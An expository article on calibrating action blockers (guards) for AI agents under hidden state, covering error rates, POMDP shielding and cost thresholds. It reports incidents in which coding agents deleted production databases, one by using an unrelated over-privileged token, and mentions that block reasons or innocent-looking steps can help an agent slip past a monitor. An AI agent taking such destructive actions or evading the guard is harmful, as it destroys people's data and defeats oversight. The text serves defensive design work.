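# How conservative an action blocker should be when it cannot see the agent's state

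## What an action blocker does and what it cannot see

An action blocker is a program outside an AI agent that allows or stops each action the agent proposes, before the action runs. Formal verification researchers call it a shield, and language model researchers call it a guard or guardrail. The agent may propose to delete a folder, refund a customer or send a file to another company. The blocker has to decide using only the information it receives, which often doesn't include the fact that would settle the decision. A strict blocker will then stop a lot of harmless work and a lenient one will let harmful actions through, so how conservative the blocker should be depends on how much of each error its operator can accept.

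### Where the blocker sits

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The model itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how that text leads to actions. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a request for the shell tool to run the command `make clean`. Ordinary software, usually the programmer's own application, runs the operation and sends the result back. The model then emits another call or finishes with an answer.

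A blocker runs between an agent's request and its execution. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users install their own check, which runs once the model has written the request's arguments. Anthropic's example is a short script that denies any shell command containing `rm -rf`, which in Unix deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The script blocks `rm -rf /tmp/build`, even though the folder's name suggests it is temporary and safe to delete. The same script would allow `make clean`, whatever that command deletes.

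What an action blocker can guarantee depends on whether every consequential call passes through it and whether the facts it observes match the real state of the world. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves mathematically that the decisions of its blocker for customer-service agents follow its written policy, but the guarantee holds only if both conditions are met. The first is easier to meet because engineers can route most calls through the blocker. The exceptions include some tools, such as web search, that run on the model provider's servers and have usually finished before the application is notified of the call.

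### Four kinds of hidden fact

A hidden state is any fact the blocker does not observe that determines whether an action is harmful. There are four kinds: the contents of the workspace, the ownership and reach of the target, what the user authorised, and the agent's reasoning.

The harm a command does can depend on the workspace, which is the set of files and settings the agent works among. A command that runs a script, for example, is as harmful as the script. Alexey Grigorev describes such a case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026). Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, works from a state file that lists what exists. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform began to build duplicates of servers that were already running. He asked Claude Code to remove the duplicates and meanwhile fetched the old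 state file for comparison. The agent replaced the current file with the old one and ran `terraform destroy`. The command deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of students' course work, along with its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see. Grigorev had read the agent's proposal and found it logical, so a human reviewer who didn't know which state file was in place also missed the danger.

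Ownership is whose thing an action touches, and reach is how far the effect spreads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's.

The problem at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, was an access token with too much reach. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent had been doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy for testing, when it found the token in an unrelated file. The AI Incident Database records that the token was meant for managing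 web domains, but that tokens at Railway, the hosting company, carried permission for everything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote that the agent's request got the same response as a request from a routine automated deployment job would have.

Even a blocker that reads everything the user typed may be unable to determine what the user authorised. In another entry in Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work in a code repository). The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, but the request did not make clear whether the user wanted that or meant only the branches on their own machine.

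Questions of ownership and consent also arise outside programming. Sankar and colleagues ran small language models as service agents in simulated shops, airlines and telephone companies. Their blocker stopped 1,702 tool calls, including 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed and 268 calls on something the customer did not own, with some calls in both groups. An order number does not show whose order it is, but the blocker could detect these problems because it checked the live customer database and kept its own record of confirmations.

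The agent's reasoning matters when the same action could serve different purposes. An agent that searches configuration files for a password may want the one meant for its task or any password that works. The blocker may be unable to tell which, partly because developers choose to withhold information from it. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what its classifier reads, because an agent could otherwise argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, which can contain planted instructions. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which does the same job for the Codex programming agent, receives the agent's visible messages and tool results but not its hidden reasoning. A harmful plan made of innocent-looking steps can therefore pass, and Anthropic leaves that case to separate monitoring of the agent's reasoning.

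### Two errors and how to count them

A missed harm is a harmful action that the blocker allows. A false block is a harmless action that it stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful:

| | Allowed | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 5 (missed harms) | 15 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 931 | 49 (false blocks) | 980 |
| All actions | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

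The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful actions that the blocker allows, which here is 5 out of 20 (25%). The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, here 49 out of 980 (5%). The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful, here 20 out of 1,000 (2%).

Each error rate has its own denominator. The false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that the blocker stops, so it can be low even when most stops are false. In the table, the blocker stops only 5% of harmless actions, yet 49 of its 64 stops, about 77%, fall on harmless work. If only 2 of the 1,000 actions were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, it would stop about 50 harmless actions and one or two harmful ones, so almost every block the user saw would be false.

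### The same command in two workspaces

The table depends on someone being able to sort actions into harmful and harmless, which is sometimes impossible from the text of the action alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks a coding agent to remove the build artifacts, which are files a compiler generates and can regenerate, and then to recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The program `make` follows recipes in a file called the Makefile, and `make clean` runs the recipe named "clean". In workspace A that recipe deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the project's entire history, while in workspace B it deletes only `build/`.

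Take a blocker that reads the request and the command but not the Makefile. Its input is the same in both workspaces, so it stops the command with the same probability in both. Call this probability *q*. The command is harmful in workspace A, where the blocker allows it with probability 1 − *q*, and that is its miss rate. The command is harmless in workspace B, where the blocker stops it with probability *q*, and that is its false-block rate. Therefore

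miss rate + false-block rate = (1 − *q*) + *q* = 1.

The argument holds however the blocker decides, whether by a list of forbidden words, a large language model that reasons for a minute, or a coin flip. Stricter instructions might raise *q* from 0.5 to 0.9, which cuts the miss rate from 50% to 10% but raises the false-block rate from 50% to 90%. A blocker that stops everything has a miss rate of 0% and a false-block rate of 100%. Making the blocker stricter replaces misses with false blocks. A more capable model does no better on this pair because its input gives it no way to tell the two cases apart.

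Most harmful actions do leave some trace in what the blocker observes, and the argument extends to them. Let *x* stand for everything the blocker observes about an action. Write *H*(*x*) for the share of harmful actions that look like *x*, *S*(*x*) for the share of harmless actions that look like *x*, and *q*(*x*) for the probability that the blocker stops an action with that appearance. Adding up over all appearances gives

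miss rate + false-block rate = Σ *H*(*x*)(1 − *q*(*x*)) + Σ *S*(*x*)*q*(*x*) = 1 − Σ *q*(*x*)(*H*(*x*) − *S*(*x*)).

The sum is lowest when the blocker stops exactly the actions whose appearance is more common among harmful actions than among harmless ones. This minimum is 1 − *D*, where *D*, known as the total variation distance, is the total of the positive differences *H*(*x*) − *S*(*x*). *D* is 0 when harmful and harmless actions look the same, as with the two Makefiles, and 1 when they never look alike.

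Suppose 30% of harmful commands name a folder outside the project, no harmless command does, and the blocker cannot distinguish the other harmful commands from harmless ones. Then *D* is 0.3, and no blocker can bring the sum of its miss rate and false-block rate below 0.7. A blocker that stops only the commands naming an outside folder reaches this minimum, with a miss rate of 70% and no false blocks. If it also stops half of the remaining commands, its miss rate falls to 35% but its false-block rate rises to 50%, for a sum of 0.85.

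A blocker that uses its evidence badly can therefore improve by judging better until it reaches the floor, but only more information can lower the floor. The floor doesn't show which error is preferable, because the sum weights both errors equally and an operator may not. For example, someone guarding the only copy of a database could reasonably choose a *q* close to 1.

In the Makefile example, the missing information is easy to get. If the agent had printed the Makefile earlier in the session, a blocker that receives tool results would receive different inputs in the two cases, and the proof would no longer apply to it. A blocker that receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands would still be unable to tell the two cases apart. Wu and colleagues built a set of such pairs for controlled experiments.

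### Responses other than allow and block

A blocker has more options than yes and no, and some of them supply the missing fact.

An action blocker can ask a person. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard with three possible answers: execute, ask a human, or refuse. One version of its instructions sends a call to a person when the action may be reasonable but lacks a safety-critical detail, relies on relayed authority or an unclear chain of authorisation, has large, irreversible effects, or covers protected items in bulk. Asking works best for questions about authorisation, because users generally know what they meant. It works less well for questions about the contents of a workspace, which the user may not know either, as Grigorev did not. People who face many prompts also stop reading them closely.

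The natural remedy for the problem of the two Makefiles is to let the blocker read the files. Claude Code offers an experimental check that starts a second agent, which can read and search files before it returns a decision. OpenAI's reviewer can also make read-only checks to gather missing context, though OpenAI notes that it rarely does. Reading becomes laborious when one script calls another, and a program may exist only in compiled form. Reading files also can't reveal an intention that the user never wrote down.

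A system can also run the action in a way that it can undo. Wu and colleagues built one that takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in a sealed container without network access, and writes a short report of what changed. A language model compares the report with the user's request, and the system then keeps the result or restores the snapshot. In workspace A, the report would list the source code among the deleted files. This process adds about half a second to an allowed command and one and a half seconds to a blocked one.

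Railway made a simpler change after the PocketOS deletion. Deletions through its programming interface can now be reversed for 48 hours. This makes a harmful deletion that a blocker misses much less damaging, though it gives the blocker no new information and changes neither of its error rates. Neither arrangement can recover a password already sent to a stranger, which is why Wu and colleagues cut the network connection before the trial run.

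Finally, the blocker can give the agent a reason for the stop so that the agent can correct its action. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's screen, the guard sends back its objection and lets the agent revise the action at most twice before the attempt counts as a failure. In the customer-service tests, the reason was the violated rule with a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Agents that received it recovered 48 stopped actions, while agents told only that the call had not run recovered 34. Giving a reason doesn't change the false-block rate, but it makes each false block less disruptive, often requiring only a single retry. The reason can also show a determined agent what to disguise, so OpenAI instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround.

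Some blockers also change the call. In Claude Code, users' checks can rewrite a tool's arguments before the tool runs. Sankar and colleagues tested a search for a nearby permitted call. If an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search returns 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

Some evidence on how strict a blocker should be comes from theory and simulation, where the researcher sets the hidden state and its probabilities. Other evidence comes from experiments that pair the same action with a harmless state and a harmful one. Developers of blockers in daily use have also published error rates, and user studies record what people do when a blocker stops them too often.

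## Theory: blocking every action that might be unsafe

Worst-case blocking allows an action only if it is safe in every hidden state that remains possible. With the two Makefiles, it blocks `make clean` in both workspaces because the command is dangerous in one of them. In the notation of the previous section, *q*(*x*) is 1 for every appearance *x* that a harmful action can have. The miss rate is then 0, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that look like some harmful one. That share is 100% in the earlier example where 30% of harmful commands name an outside folder and the rest look just like harmless commands.

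As an agent works over many steps, its actions and observations can rule out some hidden states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested a form of worst-case blocking that uses this information. The blocker tracks which hidden states remain possible and looks ahead to where each new action could lead.

### Tracking what remains possible

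The standard mathematical model for this setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a finite set of actions and a finite set of states, and the agent is in one of those states at any moment. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the state directly. It receives an observation, such as a sensor reading, and several states can produce the same observation.

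A blocker with all the probabilities could maintain a belief, which gives each state a probability and changes after every step by Bayes' rule. Engineers often don't know those probabilities. Carr and colleagues therefore use the belief support, the set of states that remain possible. Suppose the support is *B*, the agent takes action *a*, and the observation *z* arrives. The new support is

*B*′ = { *s*′ : *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) > 0 for some *s* in *B*, and *O*(*z* | *s*′, *a*) > 0 }.

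Here *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, and *O*(*z* | *s*′, *a*) is the probability of observing *z* after *a* leads to *s*′. The blocker collects every state that the action could have led to from any state in the old set, then removes those that could not have produced the observation. The calculation depends only on whether each probability is above zero.

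### The rule

The designer marks some states as harmful and some as goals. A policy is a way of choosing actions from past actions and observations. A support is "winning" if an agent starting there can follow some policy that enters a harmful state with probability zero and reaches a goal with probability one. The winning region is the set of all winning supports. The blocker allows an action only if the resulting support is winning for every observation that might follow.

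The policy cannot depend on which state in the support is the true one, so the rule is stricter than a check of each state separately. For example, a robot may face two doors, with a pit behind one and the goal behind the other. If its sensors haven't shown which door hides the pit and it has no way to look, the rule blocks both doors, even though one door is safe in each of the two possible states.

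### A worked example

Take a grid of six cells with walls around the outside:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North row | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| South row | 4 (goal) | 5 | 6 (pit) |

The robot moves one cell at a time and stays where it is if it drives into a wall. Moving gives it no information. It can also scan, which reports whether there is a wall immediately to its east. At the start it is somewhere in the north row, so the support is {1, 2, 3}.

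The set {1, 2} is winning. From there, south leads to {4, 5}, and west then leads to the goal from either cell. With that established, the blocker can check the actions available from {1, 2, 3}:

| Action | Possible supports afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| South | {4, 5, 6} | Stop, because cell 6 is the pit |
| West | {1, 2} | Allow |
| East | {2, 3} | Allow, because west then leads to {1, 2} |
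| Scan | {3} if there is a wall, {1, 2} if not | Allow, because both are winning |

The set {3} is winning because the robot can go west twice and then south. If the robot scans and finds no wall, the support shrinks to {1, 2} and the blocker allows south. The first stop would therefore be a false block in two of the three starting positions, where the robot has to scan once before it can go south.

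The blocker allows east at the start, although the move may put the robot directly above the pit. It allows moves near a hazard as long as a safe way out remains. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020), which introduced the method, proved that every subset of a winning support is also winning. An observation that rules out states can therefore lead the blocker to allow an action it would otherwise have blocked, but never to block one it would otherwise have allowed.

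### Why the rule needs a list and no probabilities

Junges and colleagues also proved that if one belief is winning, so is every other belief with the same support. If a policy has zero probability of entering a harmful state, none of its possible paths lead there, and changing their probabilities doesn't create a new path. In the grid above, the blocker therefore blocks the move south whether the chance that the robot is in cell 3 is 60% or one in a million.

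The blocker also stops a move if any possible outcome is unsafe, however unlikely that outcome is. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) gives the example of a robot on a slippery grid that moves one cell 80% of the time and overshoots by one cell 20% of the time. When the robot may be in either of two neighbouring cells, the blocker stops a move east because an overshoot from one of them would end on an obstacle.

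Engineers therefore have to supply only a list of the transitions and observations that can occur, but the list has to be complete. Suppose the floor of cell 3 is slippery, so the wheels sometimes spin and a move west leaves the robot in place. With that transition on the list, a move west from {1, 2, 3} leads back to {1, 2, 3}, and south stays blocked until the robot scans. Without it, the blocker calculates {1, 2} and allows south. If the robot was in cell 3 and its wheels spun, it falls into the pit when it moves south. The operator gets no warning beforehand, because the blocker's set of possible positions no longer includes the real one.

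Listing transitions that never happen is less dangerous than omitting real ones. Carr and colleagues proved that a blocker required only to avoid harm keeps its guarantee as long as the list contains every real transition, because extra entries can only make the blocker stricter. The guarantee of reaching the goal, however, needs an exact list. If the list wrongly includes a transition in which a jammed door opens, the calculation assumes the door will eventually open, and a robot could wait in front of it forever.

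### How a goal prevents deadlock

Carr and colleagues' definition limits what a blocker may allow but doesn't require it to allow anything, so a blocker that stops every action satisfies it.

Even a permissive blocker can end up in deadlock if avoiding harm is its only requirement. Suppose a rover has to cross a grid without emptying its battery, and standing still uses no energy. The rover can then stay safe forever by standing still, even far from any charging station. The blocker would let it drive until the next move could drain the battery, then block every move after that.

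Requiring the agent to also reach the goal changes which supports count as winning. A stranded rover can't reach its destination, so the blocker stops the earlier move that would have stranded it. In Carr and colleagues' simulation of this task, the blocker makes the rover turn back and recharge just before it could stray too far from a station. Every winning support that hasn't yet reached the goal has at least one action that keeps the agent in the winning region, since otherwise no policy could succeed from there. A blocker that allows all such actions therefore always leaves the agent at least one.

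This works only if the agent starts from a winning support. Where no safe action exists, no such blocker exists, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) recommends lowering the safety requirement if possible. The blocker also can't make the agent move toward the goal. An agent that keeps trying all the allowed actions will reach it with probability one, but the theorem sets no limit on how long this takes.

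### Results on six simulated tasks

Carr and colleagues tested the blocker with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. These agents are small neural networks, not language models. They act almost at random at first, so a blocker has many actions to stop.

The six tasks take place on grids. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move will carry it. Refuel is the rover task, with noisy readings of position and battery level. In Rocks, the agent must collect a valuable rock and leave dangerous ones alone, and it can only tell them apart for certain by sampling them from a neighbouring cell. In Avoid and Evade, the agent must reach an exit without meeting other robots, and in Intercept it must catch a robot before that robot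 leaves the grid. The models have between 37 and 5,976 states, and computing each blocker took between two seconds and just under three minutes.

The main results are averages across the six tasks for agents trained over 5,000 episodes, where an episode is one attempt at the task:

| Blocker | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| On throughout | 0 | 0 |
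| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out slowly | 27 | 5 |

These numbers must be total violations. The published caption labels them as violations per episode, but according to the same caption, an episode can contain at most one. Without a blocker, the agent broke the safety requirement in about 63% of its training episodes.

The zeros are consistent with the theorem, because the simulator follows the same list of transitions that the blocker uses. They show that the software behaves as the theorem predicts, but they are not evidence about an environment with transitions missing from the list.

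The last two rows show how much caution the agents had learned for themselves. In both cases the blocker was fully on for the first 1,000 episodes. Switching it off at once led to violations in nearly half of the remaining 4,000. In the slow version, the probability of applying the blocker fell gradually from 1 to 0, so the agent sometimes tried a forbidden action and received the penalty. The figure of 27 is low partly because the blocker was still on some of the time. The counts after training, 5 against 502, are better evidence that the agent itself had changed. An agent's clean record under a blocker is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave once an operator removes the blocker.

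Carr and colleagues gave some agents the belief support as an extra input but no blocker, and this was not enough to keep them safe either. In one Obstacle episode, such an agent estimated that moving south would earn the most reward, although this risked hitting a trap from some of its possible positions. It moved south twice and hit a trap.

In several tasks the blocker also helped the agent learn. An agent choosing actions at random in Obstacle crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the blocker, it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it found the reward far more often and could learn from it.

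The rule is least useful in Evade. The agent has to reach an escape door while a faster robot moves around the grid, mostly out of sight. It can see only nearby cells, but it can spend a turn scanning the whole grid. At one point in a recorded episode, the blocker ruled out south, and the agent went east, which was just as good. Later the blocker ruled out both south and east, and the agent scanned, which narrowed down where the other robot might be. These stops did little harm, but they also prevented little, because many of the collisions they ruled out were very unlikely. Agents without a blocker took those risks, rarely suffered for it and earned almost as much. An agent choosing at random among the allowed actions reached the door in only 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without the blocker.

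The rule can also keep an agent from reaching its goal when time is short. In Refuel, an agent without a blocker often reached its destination in under 13 steps by risking running out of fuel. The agent with the blocker kept turning back to recharge and might need several attempts, so it never arrived when episodes were very short. The difference disappeared as the researchers allowed longer episodes.

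Könighofer and colleagues found a similar drawback in a simulation where the blocker could see the state. A delivery drone had to fly past buildings in wind that sometimes pushed it off course. A blocker that tolerated no risk sent the drone the long way round a building, and the drone received less reward than under blockers that accepted a small risk and let it fly between the buildings. Unreliable sensors make the problem worse because a reading that might be wrong rules out few states. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) found that Carr and colleagues' rule can be too conservative to be usable with such sensors.

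### Building a blocker from smaller parts

A model with *n* states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports. Junges and colleagues' version of the Obstacle grid has only 37 states but about 1.1 billion supports, of which they found about 41 million to be winning. Their algorithm avoids checking supports one at a time by looking for simple policies that succeed, treating the supports where those policies work as new goals, and searching again. If the search misses some winning supports, the resulting blocker is stricter than it has to be but still safe.

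Dividing the model into parts makes larger tasks manageable. Sheng and colleagues split a map into rooms. They calculated the winning supports for the room containing the goal, then used the ways into that winning area as goals for the neighbouring rooms, and so on. Calculating the whole map at once exceeded the one-hour limit on three of nine test models. The room-by-room version finished all nine, the largest of which had about 1.2 million states, and the robot never entered an unsafe state in the test runs.

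Dividing the map into rooms can add false blocks. In one of Sheng and colleagues' examples, a robot can get safely from one cell to the goal only by going west into the next room and coming back. The whole-map calculation counts this cell as winning, but the room-by-room calculation rejects it because neither room contains a sure route of its own.

In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) run several small blockers side by side. Each one covers part of the model, such as a quarter of the grid, plus the states one step beyond its edge. It tracks which states in its part the agent could still be in, and the agent may take an action only if every blocker allows it. The researchers prove that this combination avoids harm if the parts together cover every state. They also give a procedure for reaching the goal,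 in which each part treats an exit towards the goal as its target, but they give no equivalent proof for it.

On an Obstacle grid with 257 states, the division cut the computing time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. Among the tasks whose full size the paper lists, the single blocker could handle up to 10,368 states and the divided one up to 49,235. That is nearly a fivefold increase, well short of the two orders of magnitude claimed in the abstract. Neither kind of blocker allowed a violation. During training, agents succeeded in 75% of runs with the divided blocker and 90% with the single one, but after training they succeeded in 95% with either.

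Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu chose the divisions by hand to suit the layout of each task. This is easy on a grid, where a robot can leave one quarter only by crossing a visible line. But a company's computer systems may have connections between parts that nobody has noticed, as with the access token at PocketOS.

### What the guarantee demands

The guarantee requires a finite model that includes every transition relevant to safety. Könighofer and colleagues warn that the blocker can't protect against a transition the model leaves out. Such a model is easy to get for a game, because the game's code contains all its rules. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model of a grid world with a single command, and the user doesn't have to write or read it.

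A coding agent's environment has no such rulebook. A script can start any other program, and no general method can work out in advance what an arbitrary program will do. Colleagues change the same servers while the agent is working, and remote services follow rules that their customers can't inspect. The PocketOS deletion was an example of a missing transition. An engineer listing what a token for managing web domains could do probably wouldn't have included deleting the production database, so a worst-case blocker built from that list would have allowed the call.

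*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) discusses methods that learn an approximate safety model from experience while the agent trains. A model built only from past events leaves out accidents that haven't happened yet, which are often the ones an operator most wants to prevent. These methods can support a proof of safety only with a separate guarantee that the learned model is accurate.

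Another response is to list every possibility that nobody can rule out. This preserves the guarantee of avoiding harm, but the blocker then has to stop every unread script, because any of them might delete any file it can reach. If the agent must also be certain of finishing its task, many ordinary programming jobs would have no winning support to start from.

A more practical approach is to restrict the environment enough that a complete list exists. Wu and colleagues built a sealed container in which, as long as the container holds, a script can change only files that the system can restore. A worst-case blocker could allow every script in the container without reading it, and be strict only when the results leave. The customer-service agents that Sankar and colleagues tested are similarly restricted, because they act through a fixed set of tools on a database that the blocker can read.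 Some products use a simpler version of the worst-case rule and never approve certain categories of action. None of these arrangements covers a script that has to run on a live server and that the blocker can't fully analyse, so a blocker that allows such a script accepts some probability of harm.

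## Theory: choosing a threshold from probabilities and costs

Worst-case blocking treats a one-in-a-million chance of harm the same as a 60% chance. A blocker that estimates probabilities can weigh the two differently if its operator is willing to say how bad each kind of error is.

### The rule for one action

Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the blocker observes. Let *M* be the cost of a missed harm and *B* the cost of a false block, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the action costs *pM* on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. The blocker should therefore stop the action when

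*pM* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* > *B*/(*M* + *B*).

The fraction *B*/(*M* + *B*) is the blocking threshold. If losing the only copy of the source code costs 1,000 units and a needless interruption costs 1, the threshold for `make clean` is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If 1% of Makefiles contained a recipe that deletes the source code, allowing the command without reading the Makefile would cost 10 units on average and blocking it would cost 0.99, so the blocker should block it. If only one Makefile in 10,000 did, allowing the command would cost 0.1 and blocking it almost 1, so the blocker should allow it.

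Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general form of this threshold for any decision with two options and two possible truths. Multiplying all the costs by the same number changes nothing, so an operator only has to settle the ratio of *M* to *B*:

| Cost of a missed harm, if a false block costs 1 | Blocking threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
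| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

As *M* grows, the threshold approaches zero and the rule approaches worst-case blocking, but for any finite *M* it still allows actions with a small enough chance of harm. In the grid with the pit, a threshold rule with costs of 1,000 and 1 blocks the move south if the robot has a 1% chance of being above the pit, and allows it if the chance is one in a million.

This works only if the blocker estimates *p* and *M* separately, and language models can confuse an action that would do great damage if it went wrong with one that is likely to go wrong. The costs also differ from action to action. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing an honest one costs $20 in customer annoyance, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it.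 With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. A blocker could apply a much lower threshold to actions on a production database than to actions on a temporary folder.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines, which is easy to do by accident. Suppose an operator assigns a cost of 1,000 units to each missed harm and also a benefit of 1,000 units to each harm the blocker prevents. This counts the loss of the same database twice and halves the threshold from 0.1% to 0.05%.

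### When the block itself does damage

Stopping an action isn't always safe. An agent may be halfway through a migration, moving a company's customer records from one database to another, and a stop at that point could leave both databases unusable. Call the damage from the stop *K*, and suppose it occurs whether or not the next action was harmful. Blocking now costs *K* + (1 − *p*)*B*, and the threshold becomes

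(*B* + *K*)/(*M* + *B*).

With *K* at 100 units and the other costs as before, the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Once *K* reaches *M*, the threshold reaches 100% and the blocker should never stop the action, because stopping it does at least as much harm as it prevents. In Elkan's terms, allowing the action then dominates stopping it, so the estimate of *p* no longer matters.

Before the migration begins, *K* is zero, so the blocker should do its strict checking on the command that starts the migration, while refusing still does little harm.

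### How the base rate enters

The probability *p* depends on how common harmful actions are as well as on how suspicious this one looks. As before, *H*(*x*) is the share of harmful actions with appearance *x* and *S*(*x*) is the share of harmless ones. If *r* is the base rate, Bayes' rule turns the threshold into a condition on the evidence. The blocker should stop the action when

*H*(*x*)/*S*(*x*) > (1 − *r*)*B* / (*rM*).

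At a base rate of one in 1,000 and a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1, the right-hand side is almost 1. The blocker should then stop any action whose appearance is more common among harmful actions than among harmless ones. This rule also minimises the sum of the miss rate and the false-block rate. If the base rate is one in 100,000 and the cost ratio is the same, the right-hand side is about 100, and the blocker should stop only actions whose appearance is at least 100 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones.

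If developers tune a blocker on a test set in which half the actions are harmful, its probabilities will be far too high in ordinary use. Elkan proved a formula for correcting them, which assumes that harmful actions look the same in both settings and that harmless actions do too. A probability of 90% on the balanced test set becomes about 0.9% if one action in 1,000 is harmful in ordinary use, which is still above the 0.1% threshold. If one in 100,000 is harmful, it becomes about 0.009%, and the blocker should allow the action.

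A low base rate can make most stops false even when the detector is very accurate, as in the earlier table of 1,000 actions. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for software that looks for break-ins on an office network. About 20 of the network's million daily log records come from intrusions. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000. About 66% of its alarms are then real. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate in this example. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions but raises a false alarm on just one harmless record in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms are still real.

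Under the cost formula, a blocker with a threshold of 0.1% should stop an action that has a 2% chance of harm, even though 98% of such stops would be false. Axelsson worried that a security officer would soon learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false. There were no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he drew on studies of people who run power stations and paper mills. If he is right, the formula is wrong to count the hundredth false block as no worse than the first. Where a person has to review each stopped action, a run of false stops can also lead that person to approve a harmful one.

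### Setting a limit on one error instead

Many operators would rather not estimate the cost of a lost database. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) presents a method that lets them set a maximum miss rate instead, and then looks for the guard that allows the most harmless traffic within that limit. The guard is a general-purpose language model that answers only "block" or "allow", so it has no score to adjust. The method therefore searches over prompts for the model and uses a statistical test to certify that the chosen prompt keeps the miss rate below the limit.

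Limiting the miss rate avoids having to decide how bad each kind of error is, but it ignores the base rate. A guard that misses 5% of harmful actions lets through 500 of them per million actions if one action in 100 is harmful, but only 5 if one in 10,000 is.

An operator could also insist on no false blocks, but this can mean missing most unauthorised actions. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tests every possible threshold on two scorers for guardrails that assess an agent's tool call by what influenced it. With each scorer's threshold set so that it flagged no harmless action, the one based on the Llama language model missed 36 of 48 unauthorised actions, and the one based on Gemma missed 30. Those thresholds would make sense only if a false block were much worse than a missed harm, or if unauthorised actions were extremely rare.

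In practice, people often set the threshold by intuition. *SAFETY SENTRY*, the guard that can execute, ask or refuse, has a single adjustable threshold so that one model can serve operators with different risk tolerances. The paper acknowledges that finding a good value for a new setting may take some trial and error.

### Looking before deciding

A blocker that can read the Makefile doesn't have to guess what is in it. Suppose reading it would reveal with certainty whether the action is harmful. Without reading it, the blocker picks the option with the lower expected loss, which is the smaller of *pM* and (1 − *p*)*B*. After reading it, the blocker makes no errors, so reading it is worth at most that expected loss.

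That value is low when *p* is close to 0 or 1, because the blocker would probably decide correctly without looking. It peaks at the blocking threshold, where it equals *MB*/(*M* + *B*). With *M* = 1,000 and *B* = 1, the peak is about 0.999 units. The value can never exceed *B*, however severe the possible harm, because the blocker can always stop the action without looking and lose at most *B*. When *M* is large, looking mostly prevents false blocks.

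If a look costs *c*, the blocker should look when *p* lies between *c*/*M* and 1 − *c*/*B*. The range depends heavily on *c*:

| Cost of the look | Allow without looking | Look first | Block without looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (a quick file read) | below 0.01% | 0.01% to 90% | above 90% |
| 0.9 (a question to a busy user) | below 0.09% | 0.09% to 10% | above 10% |

The costs in the table are invented, but they show why reading a file and asking a person need different rules. When a question interrupts the user almost as much as a false block would, it is worth asking only about actions that are fairly unlikely to be harmful. Reading a file has a low cost, so it is worth doing at nearly any probability of harm. Wu and colleagues' trial run in a sealed container also has a low cost.

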